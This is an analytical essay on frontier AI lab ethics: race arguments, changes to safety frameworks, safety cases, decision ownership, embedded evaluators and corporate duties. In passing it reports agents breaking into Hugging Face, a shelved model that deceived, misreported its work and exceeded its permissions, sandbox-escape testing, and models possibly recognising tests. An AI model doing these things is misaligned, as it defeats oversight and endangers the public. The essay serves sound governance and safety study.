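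Rivals' internal records could show whether they launched earlier or cut tests short because of something the lab released. If a lab holds a model back for three months and its competitors also slow down, its fear of careless rivals was exaggerated. Outsiders could also compare how often each lab's systems misbehave, because the argument assumes that the careful lab's systems are safer than the others'. The difference may be smaller than people inside the careful lab think. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports Amodei's admission that Anthropic had incidents similar to OpenAI's but less serious, and that they happened partly because Anthropic had not filtered out all of its broken training environments.

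The lab could make this easier by publishing its estimate before the evidence comes in, along with the figure that would make it leave the field. If it never writes the estimate down, it can always adjust it later to justify carrying on.

### After joining

Even if the estimate is right and the lab was justified in joining, it needs a separate justification for each dangerous thing it does afterwards. A doctor who takes a job at a badly run hospital to protect its patients can't use the hospital's failings to excuse skipping a test. The managers who received the four bad test runs had to choose between releasing the system immediately and releasing it in three months. Careless rivals would have been relevant to that choice if the delay would have let them take the lead for good, but not just because they existed.

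The question is harder if waiting would have ruined the company and another lab would have released an equally dangerous system in the same month. Waiting would then not have made the public any safer. But the company's survival would also have been worth little, because it could survive only by doing what the careless lab did, and it existed to act differently.

A lab with a good reason to join the race also needs a good reason to lead it. Amodei's "race to the top", in which a lab improves its rivals by example, works better for the leading company, but he accepts in a footnote that it works to some extent for others. Zvi responds that Anthropic could set its example from second place. He also thinks that example pulls other companies into racing for superintelligence as well as towards better practices. Amodei could answer that a company in second place has less influence, but such a company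 also speeds up the field less.

### Nobody can stop alone

Another weakness of the argument is that every lab can use it. Suppose only two labs remain, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. If one leaves, the other leads unchecked, and the risk rises to 12 per cent. If both leave, it falls to 3 per cent. Each lab is right that leaving on its own would raise the risk, but if both stay for that reason, the risk is more than three times what it would be if both left. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit calls a theory collectively self-defeating if everyone does worse by its own standards when everyone successfully follows it.

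If the two labs care only about the risk, each would leave if it could trust the other to leave too, so a promise that outsiders could verify would be enough. If they also care about money, each would do best by staying while the other left, so they would need someone to enforce the agreement.

A lab that says it can't stop alone can halt its own work, but it can't make its rivals halt theirs. Parfit discusses a similar case, in which two gunmen shoot the same man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman could have saved him by holding his fire. Parfit argues that an act can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. The set here consists of the acts of the smallest group who would have prevented the death if they had all acted differently, which means both gunmen. If any one of four labs was enough to cause a catastrophe,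 the group would be all four, and none could escape blame by saying that the other three would have caused it anyway.

A gunman who lowers his gun doesn't save the man, but he is no longer part of the group that kills him. Similarly, a lab that wouldn't help by stopping alone has one less reason to stop, but it still needs a reason to continue. If its reason is that its presence makes the world safer, it returns to the disputed choice between a 9 and a 12 per cent risk.

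This argument has some merit as a partial excuse, because it is unfair to ask one company to ruin itself for a result it can't achieve. But a lab that makes the argument implies that it would stop if its rivals did too, and we can check whether it is working toward that. It should state publicly the conditions under which it would stop, let outsiders verify that it has stopped, and support laws that would bind both it and its rivals.

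### How the argument became company policy

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The commitment didn't depend on what other companies did. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the commitment.

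Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

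The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. For its most capable future models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, it has three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that it is well ahead | It will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
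| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | It will delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has adopted a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |

The table has no row for the most dangerous situation, a close race against at least one careless rival. One such rival cancels the commitment to delay in the second row. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In April it revised the policy to make clear that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that is much less than it used to promise.

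The change has some justification. If Anthropic's leaders had come to believe that pausing alone would make the world more dangerous, it would have been dishonest to keep promising to do it. A conditional commitment can also be more useful than an unconditional one, because it gives rivals a reason to be careful. But two companies with the same conditional commitment can both keep it while racing, because each is waiting for proof that the other has contained the risk and neither has to pause first.

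People make promises partly to bind themselves when keeping them becomes hard, but Anthropic gave this one up before keeping it had required any sacrifice. It concedes that the situation it fears, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals moved on, "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic could have kept a narrower pledge without contradicting its own argument. If a lab thinks staying out would leave a 12 per cent risk of catastrophe, then by its own reckoning it makes things worse by building a system with a 15 per cent risk. So even under the replaceability argument, there is a limit beyond which a lab has to stop whatever its rivals do, and Anthropic could have said where it thinks that limit is.

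OpenAI had built the argument into its own rules a year earlier, in the April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework. It wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". But it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism from the start.

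The condition about overall risk turns the "no difference" claim into a fairly demanding rule. Suppose a careless rival has released a system with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could release one with a 4 per cent risk. OpenAI's system would be safer, but releasing it would raise the total risk from 5 per cent to 8.8 per cent (1 − 0.95 × 0.96). Applied honestly, the condition would forbid that release. The condition about being more protective than the other developer is much easier to meet, since every company in the industry could lower its safeguards to just above the level of the worst one and still satisfy it. The clause's strictness therefore depends largely on who judges the overall risk, and the clause leaves that to OpenAI.

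Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI has since started to revise the framework. OpenAI's pause in training also showed that it can hold back without waiting for others, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that it withholds models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI therefore can't claim that competition makes every pause impossible, though it can still argue that a long one would be too much to ask of one company.

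### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which in effect asks for help with the problem of stopping alone. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the three steps he proposed. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, so they could check whether it follows the practices it claims to. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whether or not anyone else took it.

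These steps suit the example of the two labs, because if each needs to know that the other has slowed down, someone has to check on site at both. Amodei wants the evaluators to be able to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company could remove sensitive information.

Infobae complained that Anthropic committed itself only to being watched, while slowing down always depended on other people. This was a fair description of the September essay, but it fits the company's later conduct less well, since Anthropic delayed a training run on its own in November. Amodei still treats any large slowdown as something that companies and governments have to arrange together.

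Some of the obstacles to a joint slowdown are real. American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that lawyers think coordination between the big labs could break it. Amodei asked the US government to consider an exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, and that he didn't think an exemption was necessary. If Lehane is right, OpenAI can't use the law as an excuse. Even if Amodei is right and the labs need permission before they can agree to slow down, the law wouldn't stop each of them from slowing down separately.

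Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, raised the familiar worry that calls to slow AI development protect the leading labs, and added that those labs could end up writing everyone else's rules. He is right to be concerned about who writes them. A pact that let the three biggest companies set their own pace would protect their market share whether or not it protected the public. That is a reason to give the decision to a public body that smaller companies can also petition, but it doesn't justify everyone continuing at full speed.

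According to NPR, Coxon wrote that warnings like the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American labs more viable. As such agreements become more viable, the argument that a lab can't stop alone becomes weaker. A lab that could honestly have made this argument in 2024, when few of its rivals wanted to discuss slowing down, has a weaker case once the heads of those rivals have publicly agreed with the idea.

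### Racing against a worse rival

Many people accept that American labs could slow down together but fear that China wouldn't. According to InfoCom, President Trump rejected the September proposals for this reason. Amodei also fears letting an authoritarian state get ahead.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task, isn't in any country's interest, even if its leaders care about nobody else. They begin by granting most of what supporters of a race believe: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first could dominate the world, a great deal depends on who that is, and somebody else is racing or soon will be.

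They model the choice as a game between two countries. The table shows one country's payoffs at each step of their argument, where higher is better. The other country faces the same choice.

| Outcome | What supporters of racing assume | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| You race and your rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
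| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| You hold back and your rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced.

The second column is lower for a mutual race because racing leaves less time for safety. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of ability before more dangerous ones replace them. Technical safety work also can't prevent every disaster. A rival that believes you are about to dominate the world has a reason to attack first, and a perfectly obedient AI in your hands would only make it more afraid. Racing also wastes much of the safety research that its supporters are counting on, because learning that a system is dangerous is of little use if you aren't prepared to hold it back.

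In the third column, winning alone is worth less, since a small lead may not let the leader dominate the others. A country slightly behind could also steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and that stopping the best-resourced states would take the fifth. A lab that races to beat an authoritarian state but can't protect its models may end up giving that state the results of its research.

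Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. In the third column, racing is as good as holding back if your rival holds back, and better if your rival races, so a player who considered only these payoffs would still race. The argument therefore also needs the claim, which they defend, that your rival is more likely to hold back if you do. Suppose your rival would hold back half the time if you held back, but only one time in five if you raced. Holding back would then be worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on average, and racing 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. This is only an illustration, since they warn that little besides the order of the payoffs is meaningful, but it shows that the better choice can depend on how much your restraint influences your rival. They also allow that extinction may be far worse than losing to a rival.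 If so, a mutual race should score below zero, and holding back could be better even against a rival who races.

They think no country is ever certain that its rival will race no matter what, so they don't say what a country in that position should do. In 2025 they saw no real race yet, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies published their models. American talk about winning a race could lead China to start one. They recommend agreements that inspectors can verify and sanctions can enforce. They are less sure about deterrence, where each side threatens to sabotage the other's most advanced projects, because that could escalate into war.

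The best case for staying ahead is that a careful developer can use its lead to improve safety. If it is level with its rivals, it will fall behind if it stops when its systems become dangerous. With a six-month lead, it can spend those six months on safety when that work matters most and still not fall behind. Safety researchers also need to study the most capable systems, and the leader has them first. If the lead would otherwise pass to a government that would take fewer precautions and use AI to entrench its own power, giving it up could be more reckless than keeping it.

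I find this a convincing argument against the United States stopping entirely while China carries on, but it justifies much less of what the labs do. The closest rivals of the leading American labs are one another, so fear of China is no reason for Anthropic to release a model before OpenAI does. If the United States is around six months ahead, its labs could slow down together by a few months without losing the lead. Better security and Amodei's proposed limits on exporting advanced chips to China would protect the lead without making anyone's systems more dangerous.

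A lead also protects people only if the lab that holds it is willing to give it up. The first row of Anthropic's policy commits the company to doing that, and Amodei writes that it has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead. Zvi replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. A lab that wanted to settle the matter could publish a list of what it gave up, when, and how far ahead it believed it was at the time.

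## What must a responsible lab do before it trains or releases a system?

Even a lab with a good reason to stay in the race has duties before it trains or releases a system, and these follow from the conditions for blame. Ignorance excuses a lab only if it couldn't reasonably have known better, so it has to find out what its system might do. Loss of control excuses it only if it didn't give control away, so it has to keep the power to stop the system. It may expose people to a serious risk only if it can justify the risk to them, so it has to tell them about the danger and prove to someone outside the lab that the danger is small enough. Since a lab knows things only through its staff, it has to protect staff who object. If it does harm anyway, it has to repair what it can, because its reasons for preventing the harm still apply.

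A lab can appear to meet each of these duties without meeting it.

| Duty | What meets it | What only looks like it |
|---|---|---|
| Find out | Tests that could reveal the danger, early enough to change the decision | Many tests, none of which could have led to a delay |
| Prove safety to others | A written argument that outsiders can check against the evidence | A report in which the lab both chooses and judges the evidence |
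| Keep the power to stop | Someone has stopped the system, in earnest or in a drill | A shutdown procedure that nobody has tried |
| Tell those at risk | Specific findings, in time for people to act on them | General warnings about AI, or details after the launch |
| Protect dissenters | Staff object before the decision, get a written answer and keep their careers | A hotline that nobody dares to use |
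| Repair | Money set aside, logs preserved, and fixes that outsiders have checked | An apology and a promise that the fault is gone |

Suppose the lab with the four bad test runs had noticed trouble in time and switched off every copy of its system. If the power companies could no longer run their networks without it, the shutdown would itself have caused a blackout. The lab can therefore shut the system down safely only if its customers have practised working without it. The lab also needed to tell those customers about the four bad runs before they connected the system to anything, since a general warning, such as an essay by the chief executive about human extinction, would not have helped them.

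Most of these duties begin before training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still training and testing them, so a lab that waits until a product is ready to consider safety has waited too long. Because nobody can repair extinction, a lab can't make up for neglecting its other duties by repairing harm afterward.

### Who has to prove what?

The managers who received the four bad runs faced two teams that disagreed, and neither had proved its case. Such a dispute leads to a release if the people who fear a danger have to prove it, and to a delay if the lab has to prove that its system is safe enough. The lab should bear the burden of proof because it creates the risk and profits from it, because it holds nearly all the evidence, and because a mistaken delay of three months does far less damage than two million deaths.

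The lab could have partly met the burden with little effort. The second team blamed a bug in the test environment, so management could have fixed the bug and repeated the test. If the system really misbehaved in 8 per cent of runs, the chance of 50 clean runs would be 0.92^50, or about 1.5 per cent. Getting 50 clean runs would therefore have strongly supported the second team's explanation, unless the system had recognised the test.

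Clean tests are much weaker evidence against rare misbehaviour than against frequent misbehaviour. A system that misbehaves in 6 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 50 in a row. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence, a lab would need about 300,000 clean runs, and customers may run a popular system far more often than that. So the lab also needs other evidence, such as evidence that its containment would hold if the system did misbehave. OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from their sandboxes, the sealed environments where it trains them.

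A safety case brings such evidence together in a written argument that a system is safe enough. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, listed the evidence Anthropic had cited in an early risk report. It included tests of general abilities and of particular dangers, an audit of the models' alignment, and trials on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic also cited its safeguards, the behaviour of models already in use, and the models' similarity to earlier ones. Similarity is the weakest of these for a much more capable model, just as past voyages were weak evidence that the next one would be safe for Clifford's shipowner.

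OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that labs should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines require a dissent report, in which another employee looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

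This is a sensible procedure, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Outsiders have good reason to accept a lab's argument only if they can check it and reject it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI research done by AI, and did not think the evidence there adequately supported the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, but METR objected to the survey's size and framing, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The review is a good example of how a safety case should work, because an outsider could follow the reasoning and identify where it failed.

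METR worked under worse conditions when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results, so readers can't know whether OpenAI would have approved a harsher one. Public grades have a different limit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but ranking first doesn't show that a lab is careful enough.

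### Rules written before the results

A lab writes a safety case about a particular system, whereas it uses its safety framework to decide, before it has any results, what would count as too dangerous and what it would do then. Deciding in advance helps because the people who set the threshold don't yet know whose launch it will delay. Once a bad result has arrived, customers are waiting and somebody can always find a flaw in the test, as the second team did. A manager who overrides a published threshold also has to explain why, while one who relies on her judgement at the time can say that she weighed everything carefully.

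OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind for its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), when an alert suggests that a model has violated a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule sets a threshold and puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that rules "do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it", and here someone still has to decide which alerts are critical and what shows that one is false.

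The labs wrote their first frameworks quickly and rather vaguely. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended them, arguing that waiting would be worse. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk of damage to a reactor core because they deal with a limited set of dangers in existing machines. Nobody could say with much confidence how much a future AI system would help someone make a chemical weapon, and that might remain so until the system was built. Mature risk management could take decades, so Karnofsky compared the early commitments to the first version of a product, which a company tests and improves. He suggested that critics focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and eventually resolve their open questions.

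Labs are open to the complaint that they revise their commitments just when keeping them would start to hurt their interests. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge supports this complaint. OpenAI's revision last August is weaker evidence for it, because the company was also tightening network access and permissions and holding back its largest training run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

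Karnofsky is right that labs should publish a rough rule now instead of a perfect one in ten years. He compares these rules to products, but a company can fix a faulty app after customers complain, while a lab that trains a dangerous system under a faulty rule may not get a second chance. His argument therefore supports writing rules early, but it doesn't justify building whatever an immature rule fails to forbid.

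Counting revisions is also a poor test, since a lab could revise its rule every month just to loosen it. A better policy would let a lab tighten its rules at any time but apply a looser rule only to later systems, and only after someone outside the company has examined the reasons. Under that policy, the managers with the four bad runs couldn't have gone ahead with their launch by changing the threshold.

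### "Who can say no?"

*Who Can Say No?*, which Rosenbacke and colleagues published in October 2026, concerns the people who have to apply such rules. Its main claim is that organisations give control away, one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to refuse. A lab may have a perfectly good off switch, but that doesn't help if no one has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use it. The paper puts three questions to anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier systems:

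1. Which people inside the organisation have the power to stop a system, and which of them answers for letting it go ahead?
2. Which outsiders check that decision, and what power do they have if they think it wrong?
3. What happens if AI systems produce new ones more quickly than people can examine them?

The first question is whether someone can stop a system, rather than only recommend a delay. Before a rocket launch, any station can hold the rocket by calling "no-go", without having to persuade anyone. The second is whether the people judging the system are independent of those building it. The third is whether the lab has set limits in advance that will make it stop, as a stock exchange halts trading when prices pass a limit it set in calmer times.

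Companies answer questions like these with statements of support, so Rosenbacke and colleagues require every answer to name a decision owner whom others can question afterwards, give the date when the arrangement took or will take effect, and include a number that someone else could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. The answer must also point to a stop mechanism that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that nobody has. They prefer "we have not yet stopped anything" to a description of a process.

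The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board only partly meets this standard. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports testimony by Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, but the group says details about when and why are lacking. OpenAI's pause in August is better documented. Help Net Security reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, stopped other risky work, and assessed each job before letting it resume.

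Before it acts on a decision, the lab must record who owns the decision, who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, whether the owner overrode a warning, and whether the lab could still reverse the decision. It adds the outcome later. If the lab also adds the objections later, the record can show that managers heard them but not that they could have changed the decision. A release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, so the record has to include earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. A supervisor reads the full record, and the public reads a summary.

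When something goes badly wrong, reviewers judge the lab's decision rather than its outcome. They ask whether the lab disclosed the evidence, stated its uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and refrained from retaliating against critics. If a reasonable decision turned out badly, the lab can use its record to defend it. Judging only results would encourage people to avoid reasonable risks, as a surgeon might keep his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

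This rule fits the view that labs A and B, which took the same risk but had different luck, are equally to blame. But only a disaster or a sign of a failed process triggers a review, so lab A might never be reviewed. If a supervisor also reviewed a random sample of decisions that ended well, the sample might include lab A's.

The paper proposes that labs publish how long they took to build each new generation of systems and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose content the team had fixed beforehand. Neither number measures safety, but a growing gap between them would be a warning that a lab is starting on its next model with questions about the last one unanswered, which the paper calls "review debt". OpenAI took about two months to understand the strange traffic that its engineers first saw in May. Development also seems to be speeding up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays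 the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

A company can use a named decision owner as a scapegoat. A lab could give the title to a safety manager, let the chief executive set the launch date, and blame the manager after a disaster. Rosenbacke and colleagues say the purpose of naming an owner is to stop decisions from disappearing into committees, not to make one person answer for a failure of the whole institution. They want an owner senior enough to have real authority over the decision, and a record of everyone else's part in it. If she could not have blocked the system over the chief executive's objection, he is the real decision owner, even if she signed the form.

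They admit that a complex failure won't always trace back to one person, and that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. A named person also can't stop a system that she can't see or that acts faster than she can respond. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. The larger limit is that the first step they propose, publication, doesn't require any lab to slow down, so a lab could publish excellent answers to all three questions and still release something it should never have built.

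### What happens to the person who objects?

Records and vetoes depend on someone being willing to report bad news. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same protection for people who object inside a lab, so they would show objectors' names to the supervisor but not to the public. They also want the person who challenges a decision to be someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on it going ahead.

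OpenAI's dissent report protects objections in a different way, by making them part of someone's job. The Catholic Church did the same for four centuries with the devil's advocate, who argued against every candidate for sainthood, and it canonised people faster after abolishing the office in 1983. But the employee assigned to write the report may not be the one who found the problem, so a lab also needs to protect employees who object without being asked.

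A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard that can be. The company fired three employees and said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak.

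Outsiders can't settle who is right without seeing what the employees shared. Labs have real secrets to protect, and a disclosure isn't acceptable just because someone calls it safety work. But staff who think they could be fired for talking to an evaluator will keep quiet, even if they are wrong about the risk. A lab can reduce this fear by writing down what employees may tell evaluators and by having someone outside the chain of command judge any alleged breach.

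### Two decisions to hold back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. It was, however, less inclined to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

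Two months later, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard before starting. The table compares the two decisions by the four parts of a real answer.

| | OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic and its next model |
|---|---|---|
| Decision owner | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems, explained the decision, but news reports don't say who made it | Amodei announced and defended it in his own name |
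| Date | No new release date | January, or later if safety work disappoints |
| Number | News reports give no failure rates | At least six weeks, with over 100 more staff moved to safety work |
| Stop | Users didn't get the model in October | Pretraining did not begin in November |

OpenAI faced much the same choice as the imagined lab when a model exceeded its permissions in tests, and it chose not to release the model. It had looked for the problem, and it told the public roughly what it found. Outsiders can easily confirm that OpenAI didn't release the model, but not how often the model misbehaved, where OpenAI had set its "bar", or whether it had set the bar before seeing the results.

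Outsiders also can't easily tell why OpenAI shelved the model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to block new OpenAI models that lacked outside safety checks, and that a Senate hearing on rogue agents was due the same week. The public was safer without the release whatever the motive, but the motive matters for predicting whether OpenAI would hold back a similar model without outside scrutiny.

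Withholding a model from customers also doesn't make it harmless. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models that users will get, which suggests a lower one for internal use. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack were running inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets new laws in California and the EU, covers only some internal use. In November, OpenAI said that it now monitors every internal deployment that involves tools. It planned to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base model and train it further. More training might remove the deception or just make it harder to detect, and someone who sees only the finished product won't know which.

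Anthropic's delay comes earlier in the process, which is an advantage because a model that doesn't exist yet can't be stolen or break out of a test. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists what the company is doing with the time. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it is replacing outside software with its own and improving its training environments. It also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious and how many remain.

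Neither Anthropic's announcement of a delay nor a later model would show outsiders whether the company would really have been ready to start in November, since a shortage of chips or an unfinished design would look the same from outside. It is also unclear what would satisfy Anthropic in January. WPXI reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't content with its progress, but it will be judging that progress when the new clusters are ready and rivals have had six more weeks. If Anthropic published its conditions in December, everyone could check in January whether it had met them.

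### Evaluators inside the building

An Anthropic employee could look up the old training schedule, and an OpenAI employee could read the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, Amodei and Altman both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

OpenAI had already tried a limited form of outside review. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The two worked under escort on the company's devices and found several weaknesses in its internal monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the removals. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its working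 safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. An evaluator that also hopes to sell its partner's products has an obvious reason to be lenient. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against commercial ties like these.

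Anthropic's later arrangement with METR is much better. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish their assessments without permission. Anthropic can ask them to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture, and they can say publicly whether they think a removal was justified. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though labs give it free use of their models.

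Six people may still be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell objects that large banks get teams of resident examiners, and that six researchers will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He thinks their number should grow with the models' abilities. His company sells security services, but his concern is well founded, since Anthropic has just moved more than 100 people to safety work that the six evaluators will have to follow.

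OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

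In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The pilots are short, the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. The three employees whom OpenAI fired in October also see the agreements as a retreat. Given these terms, that view seems right unless OpenAI widens access after the pilots.

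Even METR's place at Anthropic gives it no power to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such evaluators with bank supervisors, as Anthropic itself does, and find that evaluators lack three things supervisors have: funding that the bank can't choose to withhold, a sequence of steps from question to warning to order that the bank knows in advance, and the power to freeze a product. They propose that all the labs pay into a common fund for evaluators and sign contracts that let evaluators halt a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents work outside a sandbox. Evaluators would also have to be willing to use that power. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but didn't use the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

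## Can a company answerable to shareholders keep these duties?

METR's researchers can publish what they find at Anthropic, but they can't halt anything. That power stays with the company's managers and directors. The directors also owe duties to shareholders, who may lose billions of dollars if the company holds a system back. The law mostly doesn't force a company to put profit first, though many people assume it does. It also does little to make directors put safety first.

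Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations. Delaware law requires directors to inform themselves before they decide and to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders rather than themselves. Under the business judgment rule, judges rarely second-guess directors who do so. Even an ordinary company's board could have given the imagined lab's test team its three months and told angry shareholders that a disaster would have destroyed the business. But a board gets into legal trouble if it admits to putting the public ahead of shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist because the founders had adopted it to protect the site's public-spirited culture, not shareholder value.

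A public benefit corporation avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But the statute doesn't specify how much each should count. Directors satisfy it if they are informed, have no personal stake, and make a decision that some sensible person would approve. A board could meet that standard whether it released the system with the four bad test runs or delayed it.

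Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and at a listed company they need to own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Other people whose interests the directors are supposed to weigh, such as a farmer in Malawi, cannot sue.

### A duty to look

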